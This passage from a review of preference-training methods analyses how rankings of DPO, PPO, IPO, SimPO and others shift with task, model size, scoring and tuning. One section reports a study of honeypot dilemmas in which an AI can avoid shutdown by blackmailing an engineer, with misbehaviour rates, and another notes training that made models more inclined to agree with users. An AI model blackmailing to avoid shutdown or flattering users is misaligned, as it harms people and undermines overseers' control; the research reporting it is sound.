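DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both tasks. IPO tied for first place on summaries with the smaller evaluator, but on helpfulness and harmlessness it came 13th of the 18 rows with either evaluator and was about as likely to lose to the SFT model as to beat it. Best-of-N also dropped out of the leading group on that task.

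Across all eighteen rows, the correlation between the two tasks is 0.72 with the smaller evaluator and 0.76 with the larger one, but much of that correlation comes from weak methods that failed on both tasks. Deep Q-networks, for instance, never beat the SFT model more than 42% of the time. Among the nine methods that did best on summaries, the correlation is only 0.02 with the smaller evaluator and 0.25 with the larger one. Correlations usually fall when we look only at the top of a table, and nine methods is a small sample. Still, a team could use these results to rule out bad methods with more confidence than to choose among good ones.

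Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so near 60% its standard error is about 3.5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two methods is nearly 5. IPO's 4-point lead over DPO on summaries is less than one standard error, so it could easily be noise, and the two tied with the larger evaluator. DPO's 19-point lead on the other task is almost four standard errors. As with DPO and PPO in the summarisation example of Karouzos and colleagues, the gap clearly changed, but the evidence that the order reversed is weak. IPO against PPO is a better candidate for a real reversal, since IPO led by 12 points on summaries (about 2.5 standard errors) and trailed by 9 on the other task (about 1.8). However, eighteen methods make 153 pairs, and among that many, a similar result will often appear by chance.

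The judge's errors could also distort the comparison. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their 7-billion-parameter judge is right about 70% of the time. If it erred equally often whichever model wrote the better answer, a true win rate of w would appear as 0.3 + 0.4w. Gaps between methods would shrink to 40% of their true size, and no method's expected score could exceed 70%. But GRPO scored 75% on summaries, and the 69% scores would imply implausible true win rates of about 98%. The judge therefore probably errs more on some kinds of answer than on others, which could favour particular methods.

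The best settings changed from task to task too.

| Method | Best learning rate, summaries with rule | Best learning rate, summaries with reward model | Best learning rate, helpful/harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| IPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best-of-N | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

DPO's best learning rate stayed the same, but the best weight for its KL penalty was 0.05 with the rule and 0.3 with the reward models. REINFORCE with a baseline was one of the few methods whose best settings were the same in all three cases. A researcher who tuned IPO on summaries and reused those settings elsewhere could mistake poor tuning for an interaction. Many of the best learning rates were also the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

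Separate tuning may not have been entirely fair to IPO either. Spangher and colleagues chose the best runs by reward and overlap with reference texts, then measured win rates. They warn that some models earned high rewards while producing repetitive output. IPO's chosen run on the helpfulness task used a learning rate ten times the one used for summaries with a reward model. That run may have scored well with the reward model without giving better answers, in which case a different IPO run would have ranked higher.

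### Rankings at different model sizes

The main evidence for unstable rankings comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026). Li implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. SFT used the reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers the model had written itself. The main scores are accuracies on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

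| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO (a form of GRPO) | 32.45 | 58.00 | – | – |

SimPO was last of these six methods at 1.5B and first of five at 7B, while SFT fell from second to last. SimPO trailed SFT by 15.7 points at 1.5B and led it by 9.4 at 7B. Both gaps are more than six standard errors, so the choice of test problems cannot explain the swap. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is only about 1.4 standard errors, so SimPO may not be the best method at that size.

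The scoring rule matters more. In the accuracies above, an answer counts as correct only if it appears in the expected format. A flexible rule that searches the model's text for a number ranks the methods differently for 7B models.

| Method (7B) | Strict format | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

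Under flexible extraction, SimPO falls to fourth of five, and its lead over SFT shrinks to 0.7 points, well within noise. The flexible rule is also flawed. It lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points, though a looser rule should not lose correct answers. This can happen if the program extracts the wrong number, such as one the model wrote after its answer. Neither rule gives a pure measure of mathematical ability, and SimPO's jump from last to first depends on using the strict rule.

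A smaller reversal remains with flexible extraction. SFT beat DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B parameters but trailed it by 4.7 points at 7B, and each gap is about three standard errors. This is the best evidence in the study that the order of two methods depends on model size, though one of the two, SFT, uses no feedback.

The 3B column is weak evidence of mathematical ability. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so it usually found the answer but wrote it in the wrong form. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the flexible score, to between 40% and 45%, while SFT and DPO raised the strict score.

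The training method also changed with model size. Xiaoyi Li trained the 7B models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, but trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main table. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found little difference. But Li did not train all the weights of any 7B model, so LoRA might still have an effect at 7B that it does not have at 3B. Li also did not run SGRPO, the best method at 1.5B, at 3B or 7B because it needed more hardware, so we don't know whether it would have kept its lead.

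SimPO's low scores on the small models may partly reflect its settings. The study used β = 0.1 and a margin of γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a much larger β, such as 2. With β at 0.1, the expression inside SimPO's σ reaches zero only when the winning answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the losing answer's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. Ordinary pairs of answers have much smaller gaps, so the loss keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The settings do not fully explain the low scores, because SimPO did well at 7B with the same settings under strict scoring. Still, its last place at 1.5B is weak evidence against a well-tuned SimPO.

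The other gap is how much scores vary between random seeds. A bug originally gave every run of the offline methods the same data order whatever its seed, so repeated runs produced identical models. After fixing it, Xiaoyi Li retrained SFT and the four preference methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SimPO had originally scored 43.4% at that size, almost 5 points above the average of its new runs (36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%). The 7B scores date from before the fix, so each is effectively from one run. Some were repeated under two seed numbers, but the reported spread of zero comes from the bug.

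### Large gaps on GSM8K and tiny ones on MATH

The same 1.5B models were also tested on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The gap between the best and worst of the five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH, and the methods ranked in a different order.

| Method (1.5B) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 |
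| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 |

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* describes the ranking as inverted on MATH, with SimPO rising from last to second and SGRPO dropping from first to fourth. But the order on MATH is almost no evidence of which methods are better at it. A score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the whole spread between the methods. Five equally good models, each tested on its own set of 5,000 problems, would typically be spread over about 1.5 points. The actual spread is smaller, partly because all five were tested on the same problems and started from the same model.

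The gap does shrink, however, and this is a change of spread in the sense of the previous section. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread in average score was 0.47 points, and no method's average moved more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's. Training on school-level word problems changed performance on word problems and little else. A team could safely ignore these models' MATH ranking, but it could not use these results to choose a method for training on competition problems, because none of the models were trained on them.

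### Twenty versions of DPO

In another part of the study, Xiaoyi Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 related methods, using five seeds for each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and Li concludes that teams can safely use ordinary DPO. ORPO came closest, averaging 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. Considered alone, that 4.1-point difference has a p-value of 0.013, so a gap at least this large would appear about 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

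With 19 comparisons, some low p-values will appear by chance. The study therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. ORPO's result does not meet this threshold. The correction protects against false discoveries but makes real differences harder to detect, so the result means little unless we know the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size.

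Five seeds per method give far less than the 80% power reported in the paper for detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds, so 1 point is only about 0.4 standard deviations, not 0.8. Even for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, five seeds per method give only about 2% power at the corrected threshold. Reaching 80% power with five seeds would take a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points if both methods vary as much as DPO did. Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take about 150 seeds per method, or about 80 without the correction.

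So the experiment could have missed improvements that most teams would care about. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. An interval that allows for all 19 comparisons runs from roughly −2 to +10, so ORPO might be no better than DPO or much better. Showing that two methods are practically equal requires a different test, in which the researcher chooses a difference too small to matter, such as 1 point, and then collects enough runs to show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

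ORPO might also be expected to have some advantage here, because its loss includes the SFT loss, and SFT beat DPO by about 5 points on this task at this size. The experiment shows that SimPO, as configured, was 11.5 points worse than DPO, but it cannot show that the other 18 methods are interchangeable. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical under all five seeds, so the runs may not have been independent.

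### Bias, honesty and other alignment outcomes

Tests of mathematics and summarization don't measure much of what developers want from alignment training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested PPO and DPO on five aspects of trustworthiness. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters using SFT on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each SFT model.

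Some aspects improved and others got worse. Toxicity hardly changed. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. However, agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about a quarter, and the models leaked more private information. These results are strong evidence that one average can hide harm. They are not strong evidence that PPO and DPO suit different goals, because the two methods mostly had similar effects. SFT, which came before either method, had already caused most of the changes in stereotyping and truthfulness.

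Part of the contrast may come from how the two tests were scored. In the ethics test, the models had to say whether an action was against human morality, and every action was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, they had to say whether they agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always a bad answer. A model that learned to say yes more often would therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which fits this explanation. Adding harmless actions to the first test and unobjectionable statements to the second would separate moral judgement from a habit of saying yes.

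The more recent *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training datasets instead of feedback methods, but it addresses the same problem of choosing by one score. It tested ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas called honeypots, such as one where an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Most of the relevant experiments used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4, and the table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots.

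| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Larger version of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the honeypots. Training on this small dataset worked about as well on the honeypots as training on the largest set of honeypot-like dilemmas. On a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on honeypot-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

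This is an interaction without a crossover, since the two datasets tied on the honeypot test but differed clearly on another. It is still a serious problem for anyone choosing between them by honeypot score. Training on examples that resemble a test also makes the test less useful as a warning of misbehavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

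The evidence is limited to one company's models, and the audit covers a finite set of failures. The datasets also differed in ways other than their resemblance to the test. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the honeypots rose to 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the type of situation.

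### Different types of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback a team might collect: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain situations are, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained a reward model on each kind and used it to train agents, none of which were language models, in ten simulated environments, mainly walking robots and driving.

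The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in an environment where the agent learns to swim. Results still depended on the environment when the feedback types were combined. An average of all six reward models matched the best single type for one running robot, but for a walking robot it did no better than the average single type.

Metz and colleagues report results from five seeds and plot the range between the best and worst runs, but they do not test whether the best feedback type really differs between environments. They simulated all the feedback from the true reward, which may have favoured descriptions. Each description gave the average true reward for a cluster of similar situations, and few people could supply such precise numbers. Reward models that agreed closely with the true reward did not reliably produce better agents,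 so for language models too, a reward model's accuracy score may be a poor guide to which feedback to collect.

### Changes in order and the size of the noise

The table below groups these comparisons by what varied and shows changes in the observed ranking separately from evidence that the true ranking changed.

| Comparison | What varied | Did the order change? | Did the change exceed noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
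| Xu and colleagues, PPO and iterative DPO | PPO's settings, on code | Yes, PPO went from 16 points behind to 10 ahead | Very probably, but tuning caused it |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Training data and type of test | Yes, PPO led on coding and DPO on truthfulness | Uncertain, since DPO's lead varied widely between datasets |
| Spangher and colleagues, IPO and DPO | Training task | Yes with one evaluator, from a small IPO lead to a large DPO lead | The change in the gap did, but IPO's lead did not |
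| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SimPO and SFT | Model size, with LoRA only at 7B | Yes | Yes for test problems under strict scoring, no under flexible scoring |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO and SFT | Model size, with LoRA only at 7B | Yes, under both scoring rules | Yes for test problems, unknown for seeds |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, five methods | GSM8K or MATH | Yes | No, the methods were indistinguishable on MATH |
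| Li and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Aspect of trustworthiness | No clear change, both methods moved together | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues, two kinds of training data | Honeypots or a broad audit | No, a tie became a lead | Unclear |
| Metz and colleagues, six feedback types | Simulated environment | Yes, demonstrations won in one environment | Not tested |

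## Why the best method depends on the task

Some of the ranking changes in these comparisons are too large to be noise. If researchers knew what caused them, a team could predict which method would suit its task without training a model with every method. Most of the theory compares DPO with the full RLHF pipeline, which trains a reward model and then uses it for online training. Some of the proposed causes can reverse the order of the two methods, while others can only change the size of the gap between them.

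### Models that cannot represent the target

Theorists call a target realizable if some setting of a model's weights would reproduce it exactly. A curve is not realizable for a straight line, for example, however much data there is. RLHF has two targets. The reward model has to represent the true reward, meaning the scores behind people's preferences. The language model has to represent the ideal model, which is the reference model reweighted by the true reward. DPO has only the ideal model as a target.

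Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal model** | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

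When a language model is too limited to learn the best policy, RLHF and DPO lead it to different approximations. RLHF maximizes reward on the answers that the trained model itself writes. DPO fits preferences between answers from the reference model, including answers that a good model would rarely write. If the reward model is too limited instead, RLHF trains the language model on inaccurate scores, an error that DPO avoids.

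Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety prompts with three seeds. They treated another model's scores as the true reward. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat an online form of DPO when only the language model was limited, but lost to it when only the reward model was limited or when both were.

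This shows that the effect can occur, but the researchers created the limits by hand. A team usually can't tell which cell of the table describes its task, because it has no true reward to check against. On most real tasks both models are probably limited to some degree, and then either method could win under the theory. Shi and colleagues also argue that earlier results fit the theory, such as PPO's success on code, where software tests supply a nearly perfect reward. But they explained those results after the outcomes were known, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

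### Simple rewards and small datasets

Even when both targets are realizable, one method may need more data than the other. Suppose an answer has d features, only k of which affect the reward, and there are n preference pairs. For a constructed task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues proved that a reward model's error can shrink like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. Error here means the average squared error in the estimated difference in reward between the two answers in a pair.

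With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the real ratio could be very different. DPO needs more pairs because it has to set the probability of the first token directly, and the right probability depends on both that token's own reward and how good the likely continuations are. The continuations bring in many more features, so DPO has to learn a complicated target even though the reward is simple.

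Constants aside, the proof does not show that a practical reward model beats DPO. To reach the k log d / n rate, the reward model's training has to search every possible set of 10 features, about 2.6 × 10²³ in all. For a method that a computer could run, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n), which in the example is smaller than d / n only below about 14,500 pairs. But the proof that DPO cannot do better than d / n requires on the order of d² pairs, or a million, so the two ranges do not overlap.

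Real rewards may also be less simple than the example. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features mattered. With 1,000 features, DPO would need only about 2 to 3.5 times as many pairs as a separate reward model. In their own experiment, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO as the data shrank. This supports the idea that small datasets favour a separate reward model, but the experiment tested how well each method learned the reward, not the quality of the resulting answers.

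### Tasks where checking is easier than producing

Online training helps even when its labels come from a reward model, which is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses. Its labels on new answers therefore contain no new information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO reach the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, optimisation is exact and the ideal model is realizable.

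They nevertheless found a gap in their experiments. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. To isolate the effect of online data, they used the DPO loss and the same settings for the online and offline versions. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and their advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

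Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage probably did not come from having more examples. Online training also improved a DPO model when all the preference data came from one narrow source, so a wide mix of data was not necessary either. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for models that do well by that rule. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones did, which supports this explanation.

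If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which makes writing much easier. Online training then added only about 1 point to the offline model's win rate.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. Checking a summary then requires knowing the human version, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

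These are some of the best experiments on causes because the researchers derived the prediction from the explanation and then tested it. But each test also changed other things. The two-word task used new preferences from GPT-4o, and such short summaries may leave any method little room to improve. All the experiments used small models on summarisation tasks.

Swamy and colleagues expect a larger online advantage on tasks that need long plans, such as conversations with many turns or work by AI agents. By the same reasoning, the advantage should be small when the output is a label or a few words. But this explanation predicts only the size of the online advantage, so it cannot explain why an offline method would win, as DPO did in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments with Llama, where it beat both PPO and GRPO by more than 25 points on Reddit summaries.

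### Answers missing from the data

Xu and colleagues constructed a small example in which DPO can favour an answer that nobody has rated. There are three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beat B. If p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities under the trained model, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

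C does not appear in the formula. The loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so training can reduce it by making B much rarer than A, wherever the rest of the probability goes. The table gives the loss for β = 0.1 with invented probabilities.

| Model | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mostly writes A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 |
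| Mostly writes C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 |

The model that mostly writes C has the lowest loss of the three, though the data contain no evidence that C is a good answer. RLHF cannot produce this model because its ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive number, and C's reference probability is zero.

The example shows that the DPO loss permits this outcome, not that it usually happens. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, though, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) objected that the original example relies on the extreme assumptions that A always beats B, which implies an infinite difference in reward, and that DPO can be wrong about the reward by any amount. They proved a similar result without those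 assumptions. Suppose DPO has learned the rewards of A and B almost perfectly but makes both answers slightly too unlikely. The missing probability has to go to C, which the reference model never writes, so the KL penalty is infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

The general concept is coverage, which measures how well the reference model's answers cover those the trained model might give. For one trained model, it is the largest value of

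$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$$

over all prompts x and answers a. A large ratio means poor coverage. Song and colleagues proved that DPO's guarantee depends on the worst ratio for any model that training could produce. If the reference model writes some answer once in a million attempts, that ratio is at least a million. RLHF's guarantee depends only on models fairly close to the reference, provided the reward model's scores are bounded, because RLHF measures the KL penalty on the answers the model is currently writing.

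A remedy called HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh answers to the DPO loss and needs no new labels. On Reddit summaries with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from the reference from 69 to 49. But coverage is probably not the whole explanation, because Swamy and colleagues applied the same penalty in their online and offline runs and still found a gap between them.

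Xu and colleagues' safety experiments suggest that offline DPO is a poor choice when the rated answers look very different from what the model writes. They began with a Llama 2 model trained on general instructions and used preference data from a separate safety dataset. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe. Adding SFT on safe answers from the same dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT.

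*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeated rounds help. Each round moves the model closer to the ideal one, so its next answers are more informative. In the paper's simplified setting, the number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε² offline but only log(1/ε) online. For ε = 0.1, these factors are 100 and about 2.3. This calculation assumes that people, or a perfect substitute, label every new batch. A reward model trained once on old data doesn't meet that assumption.

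### What the starting model can already do

Online training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. If GRPO samples 64 answers to a maths question and all are wrong, every answer scores the same as the group mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 47% of groups of 64 contain a correct answer, but only 6% do if the chance is 0.1%.

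Kim and colleagues cite a worst-case proof that any method learning from the starting model's own answers needs about as many samples as the coverage ratio for the ideal model. The requirement changes if the answers come from elsewhere, because expert solutions can teach a model things it would almost never discover by itself. This is one of the few explanations that predict a real crossover, in which SFT or an offline method wins on tasks far beyond the starting model's ability and online training wins once the model sometimes succeeds.

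Xu and colleagues' results on the coding benchmark APPS look like an example. The scores are the share of problems solved in five attempts.

| Code Llama model | Introductory, SFT | Introductory, PPO | Competition, SFT | Competition, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 29.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 36.4% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 44.4% | 3.9% | 9.1% |

PPO helped the larger models but not the smallest one, even though the SFT models started from similar success rates. On competition problems, where those rates were especially close, PPO more than doubled the 34B model's score and slightly lowered the 7B model's. A shortage of correct samples therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason. Larger models may learn more from each success, or PPO's settings may have suited them better, since the published tuning experiments on code used the 13B and 34B models. A cleaner test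 would keep the model fixed and vary the difficulty of the training problems.

### Answer format and length

Some rankings change because of how a test scores answers. For example, SimPO's first place among the 7B models in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* depended on a strict rule about answer format. Length can have a similar effect when the judge scores long answers higher. A method that makes answers longer will gain on tests with such a judge but not on tests that check a final number, which looks like an interaction between method and task.

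*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3.1 8B trained with ORPO and DPO. ORPO led by 24.1% to 23.4% with length control, but DPO led by 20.0% to 17.8% without it, even though the models and their answers were the same. Neither gap is larger than noise, so this shows only that a scoring rule can change the observed order.

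Researchers can check for such artefacts with little extra work by scoring the same answers in more than one way. Swamy and colleagues calculated how well each model met the mathematical objective of training, without using GPT-4o. The online models still did better, so their advantage probably did not come from how GPT-4o scores answers.

### Unequal tuning as a rival explanation

A sceptic could still argue that most apparent interactions come from unequal tuning, as the crossover between PPO and iterative DPO on code did.

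*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026) measured how much settings matter for DPO alone. Qwen3 models of five sizes were trained with different learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model would win 84.5% of comparisons. The best settings gained only 176 points over the SFT model, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

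The best settings also depended on the preference dataset. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine combinations of settings on two datasets. For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination on the first dataset was the worst on the second. They ran each combination with only one seed, so some of this reversal may be noise.

Published comparisons often tune methods unequally. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes an initial search over seven settings for DPO and twelve for SimPO. *InCo-DPO* (2025) searched for settings for its new method but used settings recommended in earlier work for the baseline. Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score even when the settings make no difference, because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of four runs will be about 1 point too high on average, and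 the best of twelve about 1.6. This bias affects any study that reports the same scores it used to choose the settings.

The strongest evidence for the sceptic comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who gave eight offline methods the same SFT stage and a similar search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, a relative of ORPO called ASFT, reached 87.2%. ASFT normally has no β. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate by 43.4 points on summaries but by only 8.3 on chat with a larger model. Without that tuning, ASFT would have looked weak at chat and much weaker at summaries.

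Even after equal tuning, pairwise methods sometimes scored higher than pointwise ones. Pairwise methods, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, adjust the gap between a good answer and a bad one, while pointwise methods raise or lower each answer's score separately. On the Arena-Hard chat test with Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. With a 3B model, the two groups were hard to tell apart on both chat and summaries.

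Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pairwise methods have an advantage only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. In their view, a pointwise loss keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which takes up capacity the model could use for harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard tasks neither kind of method does well. This fits their results, but they offer no way to tell in advance whether a task is of intermediate difficulty. It is also another case where the gap between methods changes size but their ranking doesn't reverse.

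Tuning therefore explains many differences between offline methods, but not the online advantage that Swamy and colleagues found, because they tuned offline DPO carefully and then used the same settings online. Differences caused by tuning can also matter in practice. A team that can do only three training runs should care how well a method works after three attempts, not thirty, and a method that needs new settings for every task has a real disadvantage for that team.

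### Predicting the winner before training

Several of these explanations involve factors that a team can measure before training. A program that selects a method for each task could use these measurements, listed below, as inputs.

| What to measure | How | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the starting model | Sample many answers to a few hundred training prompts and score them | Near zero favours SFT or offline training on good solutions, and occasional success makes online training possible |
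| Match between the data and the model | Calculate how probable the rated answers are under the starting model | A poor match hurts offline methods most |
| Length of the task | Count the tokens or turns in a typical answer | Longer tasks increase the online advantage |
| Ease of checking | Compare a small and a large reward model on held-out preferences | If the small one does as well, online training is more promising |
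| Amount of preference data | Count the pairs | Few pairs favour a separate reward model |

The table doesn't show whether the models can represent the true reward, because there is no direct way to measure this. Accuracy on held-out preferences is a rough substitute, but Metz and colleagues found that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better agents.

The expectations are also untested as a way of choosing a method. Swamy and colleagues came closest when they correctly predicted that the online advantage would almost disappear on two tasks, but they did not predict that a different method would win. Most of the measurements distinguish online from offline methods and are little help in choosing between, say, DPO and IPO.

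Short training runs may be more informative. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4B model, the setting with the best early score also finished best, while the setting that was best for the 1.7B model finished worst of the nine they compared. They tested only DPO, so it is uncertain whether early scores would predict the best of several different methods, some of which may improve faster at the start than others.

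## How combining tasks into one score decides the winner

A team comparing methods across several tasks needs a rule for combining the scores, even when the methods are well tuned and the scores are exact. Different rules can put different methods first, so the winner depends partly on which rule the team chooses.

### Seven rules applied to two methods

Suppose method A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and method B scores 60, 55 and 55. The table gives the result under seven rules.

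| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average the scores | A wins, 63.3 to 56.7 |
| Standardised mean | On each task, subtract the methods' mean score and divide by their standard deviation, then average | B wins, 0.33 to −0.33 |
| Median | Take the middle score | B wins, 55 to 50 |
| Mean rank | Average the method's position on each task, where 1 is best | B wins, 1.33 to 1.67 |
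| Mean win rate | On each task, find the share of the other methods that it beats, then average | B wins, 6/9 to 3/9 |
| Pairwise majority | Compare two methods at a time and prefer the one that wins on more tasks | B wins, 2 tasks to 1 |
| Worst-task score | Take the lowest score | B wins, 55 to 50 |

Mean rank gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place. Without ties, it also gives the same order as the mean win rate, which equals (M − mean rank)/(M − 1) for M methods. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed using voting rules such as the Borda count for benchmarks instead of the mean score.

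A has the higher mean because its 30-point lead on the first task outweighs its two 5-point deficits. A is the right choice for a team that will do all three tasks equally often and values a point equally on each. A team that will do only one of the tasks, without knowing which, has a two-in-three chance of getting the better method if it picks B.

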